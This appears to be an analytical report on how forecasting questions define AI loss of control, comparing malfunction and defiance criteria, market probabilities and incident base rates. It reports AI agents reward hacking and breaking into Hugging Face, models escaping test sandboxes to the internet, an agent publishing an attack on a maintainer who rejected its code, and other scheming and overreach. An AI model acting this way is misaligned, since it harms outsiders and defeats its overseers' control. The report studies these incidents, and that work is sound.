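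### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 runs. These counts aren't enough to tell whether either criterion was met. An action can be unsanctioned without being forbidden, for example if an agent finds an open connection that nobody mentioned and looks something up. Under the defiance criterion, a resolver would need to know whether the agent had been ordered not to take the action and took it anyway to complete its task. The malfunction criterion would require that at least one of the 19 actions did damage that the institute couldn't stop in time.

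The number of incidents depends heavily on the unit of counting. Someone resolving a question about the number of loss-of-control incidents in 2026 could count the institute's tests as one incident, 10 or 19, and the attack on Hugging Face as one or 700. Anthropic counted three incidents in six runs, because four of the runs hit the same company.

Rates are just as hard to compare. Anthropic's six runs are about 1 in 23,500 of those it reviewed, compared with about 1 in 12 for the institute. But Anthropic counted only runs in which an agent broke into a real organisation, while the institute counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet. The tests and models may also have differed. Averaging the two figures would therefore be misleading, and the gap between them may not reflect a difference in safety.

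This table shows how the wording affects each case.

| Incident | Malfunction, if ignorance counts | Malfunction, if damage must continue after the operator notices | Defiance, "against its instructions" | Defiance, "against what its users intended" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | YES | NO | YES | YES |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | YES | NO | NO, unless safety training counts as an instruction | YES |
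| Claude Mythos 5 | YES | NO | NO | YES only if mistakes count |
| Anthropic's research model | YES | NO | NO | YES only if mistakes count |
| UK institute's runs | Depends on the damage | Depends on the damage | Depends on the orders and the goal | Depends on the goal |

### Four names for the same events

People have described these incidents as misconfigurations, security failures, alignment failures and losses of control. More than one of these descriptions can fit the same incident, because each concerns a different aspect of what happened.

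Misconfigured test environments explain how Anthropic's models reached the internet. Anthropic calls its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), another entry with AI-generated text in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the breaches to a malfunction caused by the misconfiguration. But misconfiguration can't explain why only one of the three models stopped after realising that its target was real, because all three had a live connection. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

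"Security failure" fits OpenAI's case better, since its agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic's models also "broke out", but Anthropic says they used an open path and never deliberately tried to escape. Weak security explains how OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they tried to.

In its summary of the investigation, OpenAI itself describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The full report attributes the attack partly to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this, and that the research model probed systems outside its tasks more often as one of its training runs went on. The report also calls the incident an "outlier scenario" arising from a rare combination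 of events, but this is hard to reconcile with its timeline, in which agents had been improvising message boards and getting onto the internet since May.

Whether either company lost control depends on the definition. OpenAI began shutting down the runs within hours of the alert, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Recovery was probably too easy for either case to count under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI's case would easily meet the EU Code's looser criterion of being unable to "reliably direct" a model.

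Less formal labels are even less reliable. On his software blog, Willison (2026) files the Hugging Face attack under "accidental-cyberattacks". He also quotes the chief technology officer of Modal, a cloud company, who called the attacker "the rogue agent". The agents had used servers belonging to one of Modal's customers. Both descriptions are defensible, because OpenAI's staff didn't intend an attack but the agents carried one out on purpose. When Hugging Face's chief executive said there was "no malicious intent", he was talking about OpenAI, but a careless resolver could mistake this for a finding about the agents.

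A resolver applying the defiance criterion needs evidence about motive, and so far companies decide who sees it. METR has called on companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the "motives" behind the most serious, according to The Decoder. For the Hugging Face inquiry, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI at its invitation and used about $400,000 of computing credits it provided. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions. When Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, it was discussing a similar review with METR.

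## How have forecasting questions worded the difference?

Most people who write forecasting questions about AI accidents avoid asking about motive. They restrict which incidents count by how advanced the system was, how careful its operators were, or how strong the proof must be. These restrictions often exclude both some malfunctions and some acts of defiance.

Most of the questions below come from Metaculus or Manifold. Manifold is a prediction market where people bet on outcomes, mostly with play money, and the price serves as the probability. The person who wrote a Manifold question usually resolves it, so their replies to traders can matter as much as the question's written rules.

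### Unexpected behaviour without negligence

Two Metaculus questions have titles that begin *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. One requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of economic damage, and the other requires at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a LessWrong post that compares forecasts, reports that both require "an AI system behaving unexpectedly". A disaster doesn't count if a human ordered it or caused it through negligence, such as by failing to monitor the AI properly.

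A program with a broken sensor and an agent that copies itself to avoid a shutdown both behave unexpectedly, so both could count despite the word "malfunction" in the titles.

The negligence exclusion would very probably rule out the Knight Capital case, even if the firm's router had been an AI and its loss three times as large, because no one checked the installation or read the warning emails. Even if the exclusion applies only when negligence was the main cause, it would probably still cover this case, since the software did what its code specified and it is hard to name a more likely main cause.

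A strict reading of the exclusion would remove most other accidents too. Each of the 737 MAX crashes killed more than 100 people, but congressional investigators blamed failures at Boeing and its regulator. A strict reading could also exclude defiance. If OpenAI's agents had done $1 billion of damage at Hugging Face, a resolver could still rule NO, because OpenAI's staff had looked into an alert two weeks earlier and let the run continue.

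Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least a million deaths* has a similar rule. The AI's actions must be "not reasonably predictable by its operators", and incidents don't count if the operators knew of the risks and ignored them. AI companies publish warnings that their models might resist oversight. If a model later did so and killed a million people, the company's warnings would be an argument for resolving the market NO. The market's eight traders gave "Never" a 22% chance.

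A Metaculus question by dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to "an AI cyberattack" before 2025. This wording left out negligence. Forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it resolved NO. The title doesn't distinguish an attack that hackers ordered from one that an AI began on its own.

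Metaculus lists related questions beside dschwarz and will_aldred's. In about mid-October 2025, that list showed the $1 billion malfunction question at 80%, from 141 forecasters, and the $200 billion one at 40%, from 41. These probabilities are high for disasters that involve no negligence. Forecasters may expect accidents that careful operators couldn't prevent, but some probably answered based on the question's title rather than its full conditions.

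The 40% estimate is also unstable. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, cited 25% for the same question in October 2024, and the estimate was still 25% when Metaculus had 36 forecasts. It then rose 15 points while only five more people joined.

### Advanced systems only

Manifold's question on whether AI will cause an incident resulting in $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths counts each death as $10 million of damage. The AI must be "sufficiently advanced", which rules out traditional software bugs and simple models with one narrow purpose, such as speech recognition. (The LessWrong post mistakenly says the question requires a narrow-purpose model, which is a reason for some caution about its account of Metaculus' rules.) The question's examples of a YES include the crash of a plane that an AI was flying and the collapse of a building that an AI designed, neither of which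 requires the AI to disobey anyone.

Knight's loss would not qualify because Power Peg was ordinary software. The imaginary trading model that replaced it might not qualify either, since trading shares is arguably one narrow purpose. If so, it would be excluded even in the version where it ignored an order to stop because continuing to trade earned a higher score. The author presumably wanted to exclude dull accidents, but a rule about the type of system can also exclude defiance.

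The question also excludes any "zero-sum temporary market crash that soon recovers" and gives the flash crash of 2010 as an example. Knight's case would fit that description only in part, because much of its loss was other traders' gain but Knight didn't get the money back.

In the comments, a trader raised a case where humans failed to check on an AI even though their contract required it. The author, Oleg Eterevsky, called this "a clear YES", because he cares about whether a sufficiently general AI took unintended actions. The same case could therefore resolve YES on Manifold and NO on Metaculus.

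Another trader suggested that ChatGPT might have written the bug behind the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty security update crashed millions of computers. Eterevsky hesitated to blame an AI for code that a human had reviewed, edited and submitted. But he would count a disaster that a human ordered, as long as the AI planned it. Such a disaster meets neither of our criteria, because the human intended the damage and the AI followed instructions. On 30 October 2025, the market probability of an incident was 25% by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030.

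Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* doesn't require defiance. It "doesn't matter how closely the agent was following instructions", as long as the instructions had no harmful intent. The company must be worth more than $10 billion, and must lose over $1 billion, go bankrupt, or lose half its market value. Damage from faulty code written by an agent counts if the agent deploys the code itself, but not if a human approves it.

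That rule is easy to apply. But the company's own insiders must also have activated the agent, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would resolve NO no matter how much damage it did. Someone using this market to forecast harm from defiant agents would miss their attacks on outsiders. The market stood at 21% on 19 April 2026, with seven traders.

Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, a question about harm within three days, suggests asking who is "legally (or morally) at fault". This could cover a self-driving car that hits someone without disobeying anyone. But courts assign legal fault to people and companies, so a resolver would mostly have to judge moral fault. People who disagree about whether software can have intentions will probably also disagree about whether it can be morally at fault.

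### Three clauses and an "or"

Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* comes closest to asking about "loss of control" by name. It covers 2026 and sets a damage threshold of $100 million. An AI system meets its definition if it does any one of three things:

- operates in ways its developers didn't intend
- "evades human oversight"
- "behaves autonomously in harmful ways".

Because the clauses are joined by "or", the question resolves YES if the first alone is met. The chlorine accident would therefore count if an AI ran the water utility's dosing program and the damage was large enough. Only the second clause suggests defiance, and it doesn't have to be met. Replacing "or" with "and" would make the question far narrower, though it still wouldn't require the system to have a goal.

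The rules then narrow this by resolving the question NO if the system "was operating as designed (even if harmful)". Software can follow its design exactly and still do something its developers never intended, as Knight's router and the 737 MAX's MCAS did. Both cases resolve NO if "as designed" means as the code specifies, but could resolve YES if it means as the designers wanted, assuming they count as AI. Wiener's bottle factory, which pursues the target it was given even though that target is wrong, resolves NO on the first reading and is doubtful on the second.

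The background notes leave this unclear. They distinguish "poor design" from true loss of control, but a poorly designed system is the kind that operates in ways its developers didn't intend. Manifold labels the description as AI-generated, so the author may not have considered the conflict.

One trader found it hard to imagine a $100 million incident without an AI autonomous enough "to root itself permanently in some unsecured servers". Power Peg, which had no such ability, cost Knight more than four times that amount. The trader was thinking of defiance, and anyone who priced the market that way would set the price too low if its author applied the first clause as written. The price was 25% on 9 May 2026, and it is impossible to tell how much of that reflected the possibility of runaway automation.

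*Probability of AI caused disaster* describes a series of Manifold questions on catastrophes before 2029 that also join alternatives with "or". The AI must act maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement, and following an authorised human's orders doesn't count. "Maliciously" suggests an AI with its own aims, while "poor judgement" would cover a mistake.

### Proof of malice

Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* listed possible incidents, two of which had to be directly attributable to "misaligned agent behavior". ProjectVictory, who wrote the question, promised to be strict and required that somebody had "unambiguously demonstrated that AI system acted maliciously and intentionally", in pursuit of goals beyond what its users or developers intended.

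A trader called WilliamGunn replied that there was "No way this is going to resolve yes for anything", and that the result would reveal more about the resolver than about AI. He argued that evidence in such cases is never direct and unambiguous. He suggested either rewording the question as "Will I believe that...", so that traders would know they were forecasting the author's judgement, or relying on a public database of AI incidents.

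ProjectVictory answered that the misaligned-agent options were deliberately strict and should resolve YES mostly if something new happened, not on speculation or rumours. The market was a reaction to a looser one on Manifold about the first "real" AI safety incident. ProjectVictory had complained that the looser market relied on its author's assessment, and a commenter there pointed out that a malfunctioning Tesla could already have satisfied it.

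WilliamGunn was right that most incidents would never meet this standard, but the evidence from 2026 suggests he was too pessimistic about establishing intention. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents wrote reasoning that stated their intent about as plainly as one could expect from a language model.

Malice and unintended goals are harder to establish. The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them, which is hardly a goal beyond what OpenAI intended, and they showed no sign of intent to harm Hugging Face. A strict resolver could therefore rule NO on an incident that clearly meets the defiance criterion.

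Traders acted as if the standard could be met. On 24 May 2025, when the market had 27 traders, a serious incident from a misaligned agent stood at 47% and a cybersecurity incident at 46%. Traders may have paid more attention to the short labels than to the definitions.

### Questions that experts proposed

From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried basing forecasting questions on what experts would want to know. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews of about an hour with 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts). Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening.

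The institute's staff turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions. For each draft, they imagined events that would wrongly count as a YES or a NO, and considered how easy the question would be to resolve. The researchers found only two questions about power-seeking or deceptive behaviour in a comparison set of 265 AI questions, nearly all from Metaculus and Manifold.

Their own question on deceptive behaviour resolves YES if, by 2030, there is a costly incident and AI developers or relevant experts then conclude that a leading lab's system behaved deceptively. The resolver doesn't have to work out a motive, because the answer depends on someone else's fault analysis. But the question could also resolve NO because a developer never investigated, or because it cleared its own model. An AI could also deceive without disobeying, for example by misleading the public on its developer's instructions.

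The **power-seeking** question is whether, by 2050, developers will have tried to disable or destroy an AI system of their own that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it showed power-seeking behaviour. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* lists these behaviours, which include autonomously acquiring a lot of computing power, taking control of a bank account, manipulating humans, infiltrating infrastructure, spreading itself, evading its developers' attempts to curtail it, and hacking.

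Every item includes the word "autonomously", but none includes "against instructions". An agent that hacks a practice target because a tester told it to could qualify if it chose each step itself. A faulty program that keeps ordering more servers could also qualify, even if it had no goal. A resolver can observe all of these behaviours from outside, which makes the question easier to resolve, but the list allows malfunctions to count even though the title is about seeking power.

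A second mismatch is that the title uses "due to" while the rules use "after". If a model hacked something and the company retired it a year later for being too expensive, the question could still resolve YES. A resolver would also have to decide whether OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack, which was to stop the runs and restrict access to its research model, counts as disabling the model.

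The question on **administrative disempowerment** doesn't specify a cause. It resolves YES if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things on a large scale, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A buggy fraud detector could cause such a freeze, and so could an AI that defied its operators or one that a government had ordered to punish the government's opponents.

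McCaslin and colleagues then measured how much forecasters would learn about extinction from the answer to each question. Their value-of-information score combines how likely the event is with how much it would change a forecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction. A score of 0% means the forecaster would learn nothing from the answer, and 100% means the answer would remove all their uncertainty.

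| Question | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive behaviour, by 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% | 32% | 66% |
| Power-seeking, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% | 38% | 54% |
| Administrative disempowerment, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% | 16% | 37% |

Most of the 3.55% came from one of the eight superforecasters who rated both questions, so the scores don't establish that disempowerment is twice as informative as power-seeking. This person gave the event only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of the extinction risk they saw (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%) was therefore in worlds where the event had happened first. Their score was 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%.

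The experts ranked the two questions in the opposite order, but there were even fewer experts. Avital Morris, one of the researchers, stressed in a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) summary that only four to six experts had forecast each question. Within each group, none of the differences between average scores was statistically significant.

The highest score from superforecasters was 6.34%, for a question about whether an AI will kill more than a million people and experts will then judge the global response ineffective. The question requires that no human intended the deaths, so either a malfunction or defiance would count. One strong opinion again accounted for much of the score, but the result fits a broader pattern in which these superforecasters cared more about concrete harm, while the experts gave more weight to whether anyone had managed to align advanced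 AI.

### Why the probabilities can't be compared directly

The table gives the latest probability for each of the main questions. The power-seeking figure comes from the Manifold version of the question, which had eight traders, not from the institute's own survey.

| Question | Rule that decides what counts | Least harm | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, smaller malfunction question | Unexpected behaviour, no negligence | 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2031 | 80% (October 2025) |
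| Metaculus, larger malfunction question | The same | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | End of 2031 | 40% (October 2025) |
| Manifold, AI incident | Advanced AI, no traditional bugs | 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2030 | 71% (October 2025) |
| Manifold, loss of control | Any of three clauses | $100 million | End of 2026 | 25% (May 2026) |
| Manifold, damage from a company's own agent | Obedience is irrelevant | $1 billion, bankruptcy or half of market value | End of 2026 | 21% (April 2026) |
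| Manifold, serious incident from a misaligned agent | Proof of malice and intention | One death, a serious injury or $100,000 | End of 2025 | 47% (May 2025) |
| Manifold, power-seeking | A listed behaviour, then an attempted shutdown | None | 2050 | 66% (May 2025) |

The probabilities in the table are not directly comparable, because the questions have different damage thresholds and time frames. The 47% for a malicious AI requires only $100,000 of damage, while the 25% for an ordinary loss of control requires $100 million. The power-seeking question requires no damage and has 24 more years to run than the loss-of-control question.

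Even the two most similar questions are hard to compare. The smaller Metaculus question and Manifold's AI incident question share a threshold, but the Metaculus deadline is a year later. Metaculus excludes negligence, which should make its question harder to satisfy, yet its probability is nine points higher. The extra year might explain that, or the two sites might have different kinds of forecasters, or some forecasters might not have read the rules.

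Some of these markets have too few traders to support fine distinctions. In the series on catastrophes before 2029, *Probability of AI caused disaster* found market probabilities of 56% for an AI killing at least 10,000 people and 55% for it killing at least 1,000. The first can't be more likely than the second, because any event that kills 10,000 people has also killed 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders.

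The 2025 incidents market allows a better comparison, because its options shared a deadline, a group of traders and a definition of a cybersecurity incident. Traders gave 64% to an incident caused by AI-written code and 46% to one caused by a misaligned agent. The 18-point gap is in the expected direction, since a bug is enough for the first option but the second requires proof of malice. The gap is still an imperfect measure of how much the choice between the two criteria matters, because a bug in AI-written code may do damage long after the AI has finished writing it, in a program that the operators could have switched off at any time.

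## How much does the choice change the probability and the date?

Since market prices can't isolate the effect of the definition, forecasters can instead estimate how often each kind of event happens and use those rates to calculate the probability under each definition. They can count past cases of runaway automation, but there are very few recorded cases of goal-directed defiance.

### Ten events since 2010

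The table below lists ten well-known cases of software doing damage before anyone stopped it. It treats people who didn't know what was happening as unable to stop it. The list is incomplete, so counts based on it are more likely to be too low than too high.

In the flash crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the US futures regulator reported that a fund company's program had been selling 75,000 stock-index futures at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. In August 2013, a fault at the Chinese broker Everbright Securities sent out billions of yuan of unwanted buy orders. China's securities regulator put the loss at about 194 million yuan, or $32 million.

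In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The bank lost about $50 million. Parametrix, an insurer, estimated that the CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft.

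*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes two recent cases involving AI agents. Kiro, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business AWS, chose to delete and recreate an environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Another agent managed a cryptocurrency's reserves. A stranger asked it for a small sum and manipulated it into sending tokens worth about $270,000.

| Date | Event | Damage | Over $100 million? | Automated decision? | Learned model? |
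|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | US flash crash | Hundreds of billions of dollars in share value, mostly regained | Only if temporary falls count | Yes | No |
| August 2012 | Knight Capital | $461 million | Yes | Arguable | No |
| August 2013 | Everbright Securities | About $32 million | No | Yes | No |
| October 2018 | Lion Air 737 MAX | 189 deaths | Yes, if deaths count | Yes | No |
| March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX | 157 deaths | Yes, if deaths count | Yes | No |
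| May 2022 | Citigroup | About $50 million | No | No, a typing error | No |
| July 2024 | CrowdStrike | $5.4 billion | Yes | No, a bad update | No |
| Winter 2025–26 | Kiro at AWS | No published figure | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Winter 2025–26 | Cryptocurrency agent | $270,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No published figure | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

A threshold of $100 million leaves four clear cases: Knight, CrowdStrike and the two plane crashes. This total values each death at $10 million, as in one of the Manifold questions. The flash crash is a fifth case if a temporary fall in prices counts as damage.

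Requiring an automated decision then removes CrowdStrike, because the update crashed the computers that installed it. Knight is harder to classify. Its router chose every trade, but only because a technician had botched an update. Knight would count under a rule based on what did the damage, but not under one based on what started it. That leaves two to four events, depending on whether Knight and the flash crash count.

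Requiring a learned model removes all of these. Kiro's outage and the attack on Hugging Face could still qualify, but only if somebody showed that they cost more than $100 million. The attack on Hugging Face is the only event in the table that clearly meets the defiance criterion.

### From a rate to a probability

Four events above $100 million in just under 17 years is about 0.24 a year. Forecasters often convert such a rate into a probability by assuming that the rate stays constant and that one event doesn't change the chance of another.

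At a rate of 0.25 a year, the chance of an event on any given day is about 0.25 ÷ 365, or 1 in 1,460. The chance of a quiet day is 1 minus that, and the chance of a quiet year is the quiet-day figure multiplied by itself 365 times. With shorter and shorter intervals than a day, the result approaches exp(−rate × years), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The probability of at least one event is whatever is left:

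**P = 1 − exp(−rate × years)**

Suppose there are on average 0.25 runaway events a year that involve no defiance and 0.05 defiance events a year, or one every 20 years. All of them exceed the same damage threshold, and none is halted in time. The first rate is close to the one from the table, and the second is invented.

If a question accepts either kind of event, the combined rate is 0.30 a year. The rate is the same under the malfunction criterion because nobody halted any of these events in time. At that rate, the probability of at least one qualifying event over five years is 1 − exp(−1.5), or 78%. Under the defiance criterion, it is 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22%.

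| Years until the deadline | Either kind of event | Defiance only | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 5% | 21 |
| 5 | 78% | 22% | 56 |
| 10 | 95% | 39% | 56 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 63% | 37 |

The gap between the two probabilities is widest at about seven years, at 58 percentage points. Over shorter periods both probabilities are low, and over much longer ones both approach 100%. The choice of criterion therefore matters most for questions with deadlines of five to ten years, which are common on forecasting platforms.

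The median date changes even more. Under these assumptions, the median time to the first event is 0.693 ÷ the annual rate, which is 2.3 years if either kind counts and 13.9 years if only defiance does. Counting from October 2026, the same forecaster could give a median date for AI loss of control of early 2029 or of 2040, depending only on the definition. The chance that the first event is defiance is 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or one in six, and it doesn't depend on the deadline.

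### When the rate isn't constant

Both assumptions behind the formula are doubtful for AI. The rate of defiance may rise as companies give agents more access and harder tasks. In that case, a forecaster can replace "rate × years" with the total number of events expected by the deadline.

Suppose the defiance rate is 0.05 events in the first year and doubles every year, reaching 0.8 in the fifth. The expected number of events over the five years is then 1.55, and the probability under the defiance criterion rises from 22% to 79%. If other runaway events continue at 0.25 a year, the probability of at least one event of either kind is 94%. The gap between the criteria shrinks from 56 percentage points to 15, so the choice of criterion matters less to a forecaster who expects defiance to grow rapidly.

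Events can also come in clusters. One badly trained model might cause ten incidents in a week before its developer withdraws it. Those ten incidents raise the average rate as much as ten separate ones would, but they can resolve only one question. If events tend to cluster, the formula overestimates the probability of at least one event. Rules that count each agent separately make this error much worse, because the attack on Hugging Face alone would then count as about 700 events.

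### How little a clean record proves

A kind of event that hasn't happened in two years of observation could still have a rate of about 1.5 events a year. This is the highest rate compatible with the observation at 95% confidence. At that rate, two years would pass without an event only 5% of the time, which is the condition exp(−2 × rate) = 0.05.

At 1.5 events a year, an event within five years would be practically certain. The true rate may well be far lower, but the two years without an event are too few to show that. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the number of years without an event, so ruling out a rate above 0.05 a year would take 60 such years.

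The table of events contains no confirmed case of a learned model doing more than $100 million of damage since the start of 2010. If every year counts equally, this gives an upper limit of about 0.18 such events a year, or a 59% chance of at least one in five years. But companies have only recently begun giving capable agents access to production systems, so the earlier years are weak evidence of how often these agents fail.

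Having a few events to count is only slightly better than having none. Even if the table were complete, four events in just under 17 years would be compatible with any rate from about 0.07 to 0.61 a year, or a five-year probability from 28% to 95%. A forecaster who says 78% from this list is giving the middle of that wide range.

### What the MIT tracker counts

The five-to-one ratio in the example was invented. The MIT AI Incident Tracker seems to offer evidence of the real ratio. It uses a language model to sort reports from the AI Incident Database into 24 categories, including "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" and "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail to perform reliably.

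The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives counts for 988 incidents. A model put 261 of them under AI safety, failures and limitations, and 253 of those under lack of capability or robustness. If the subcategory counts add up to the category total, as they should, at most eight incidents are left for AI pursuing its own goals and three other subcategories combined. Incidents involving unreliable systems would then outnumber those involving AI pursuing its own goals by more than 31 to 1.

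A newer export, from 10 June 2026, has 1,498 incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that 314 of them fall under safety, failures and limitations, but doesn't break this number down. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page says only that the "overwhelming majority" of incidents in this group come from lack of capability or robustness.

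If the ratio of 32 to 1 also held for large accidents, 0.25 malfunctions a year would imply about 0.008 defiance events a year. The five-year probability under the defiance criterion would then fall from 22% to 4%. There are several reasons not to rely on this estimate.

Neither category matches a criterion for loss of control. The definition of the own-goals category includes acting "in conflict with ethical standards", which an AI can do without disobeying anyone. The lack-of-robustness category includes chatbots that give unreliable answers, even if their operators could switch them off at any time.

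The own-goals category is also so small that labelling errors could account for all of it. It contains at most eight incidents, and if the model mislabelled 1% of the 988 incidents, about ten labels would be wrong. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports encouraging results from a test of the labels against the consensus of two human reviewers. But the test covered ten incidents, only two of them from the safety and failures group, which is too few to detect a 1% error rate.

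The model assigns each incident only one category, even when several apply. It could reasonably classify the attack on Hugging Face as a cyberattack, and the clearest known act of defiance would then be left out of the count.

A forecaster could also overcount defiance by using the wrong label in the tracker, which records whether each incident was intentional and whether an AI or a human was the main cause. The counts imply that at least 127 of the 988 incidents were both intentional and caused mainly by an AI. These may not all be defiance, because the definition of "intentional" includes an AI that somebody programmed to deceive. The same database therefore yields either at most eight cases of defiance or at least 127, depending on which label the forecaster uses.

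Finally, the tracker can include only what people submit, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* warns that this voluntary reporting causes sampling bias. The dates are also an unreliable guide to trends. Atherton (2026), reviewing the database's latest additions, writes that it added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, but that some came from working through older reports. A sudden rise in entries may reflect an editor's research more than any real increase in incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) also points out that there is no agreement on whether near misses count, or whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

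### What the Centre for Long-Term Resilience counts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, searched for the behaviour that the MIT tracker hardly ever records. They count both scheming and "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be covert or misaligned without being both.

They collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X, published between October 2025 and March 2026, that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception or alarm. Each post included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 on the strength of its evidence for scheming. They kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged duplicates, which left 698 incidents.

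| Score | Incidents | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 516 | Scheming-related behaviour is the likelier explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful |
| 6 | 152 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity |
| 7 | 29 | Strong, verifiable evidence of something that is clearly not an ordinary error |
| 8 | 1 | As for 7, but more severe or more clearly strategic |
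| 9 | 0 | Unambiguous evidence of a serious incident |

Only 30 of the 698 incidents, or 4%, scored high enough to rule out an ordinary error. The one that scored 8 involved an agent that had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no request for such a post. But unless the instructions also included a rule against it, even this case would meet only the looser version of the defiance criterion, "against what its users intended".

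The list also appears to include the Summer Yue inbox case, whose cause is still unclear. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that distinguishing scheming from malfunction is perhaps their most fundamental difficulty. They told the model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but the boundary between being bad at following instructions and pursuing different goals remains blurred.

On 52 posts that two experts had also scored, Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other. This is a better test than the MIT tracker's, but it shows only that the model scores a post as an expert would. Neither the model nor an expert can tell from a screenshot what the agent had in its memory.

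Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7. Some of the increase could be because agents became more likely to scheme. But several companies released new agents during those months, so more people were using them, and users may also have become more likely to report what they saw. Nobody can calculate a rate per use without knowing how many times agents behaved properly.

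Dividing the 698 incidents by the MIT tracker's 253 would not give a meaningful proportion. The study has no count of malfunctions because its scoring system discarded ordinary errors. The two projects also draw on different populations, and each mostly finds what its sources are likely to report. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news stories, which favour visible harm. The posts on X come disproportionately from software developers, who notice when a coding agent ignores a rule.

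The study found that the most damaging incidents, such as deleted databases and the AWS outage, were hard to attribute to scheming and might be better explained by limited capability. This suggests that raising the damage threshold would, for now, exclude more cases of defiance than of malfunction.

The centre has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice June's figure, and more than 1,600 so far in 2026. In one, an agent removed another gym member from the waiting list for a class so that its user could have the place. A forecasting question that used the observatory's definition, with no damage threshold, would resolve YES within a day or so.

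METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more selective. It lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, including 25 that involved both deception and going beyond the task. But METR chose 18 of the 44 from its own evaluations because they seemed the most interesting, and took another 21 from Anthropic's published documents. The list is therefore evidence that such behaviour happens, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

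The ratio of defiance to malfunctions is very uncertain, and this matters much more if a question counts only defiance than if it counts both. If malfunctions occur at a rate of 0.25 a year, and defiance is anywhere from as rare as the MIT tracker's ratio implies to as common as malfunctions, the five-year probability of either kind of event ranges from 72% to 92%, but the probability of defiance ranges from 4% to 71%.

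### What forecasters expected in mid-2026

Forecasters can also use judgement where data are lacking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026, on the probability of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%.

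Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. A constant rate of 0.04 a year would give about 20% by 2031, about 32% by 2035 and 62% by 2050. The experts' answers are therefore close to a constant rate, with slightly less risk in the next few years.

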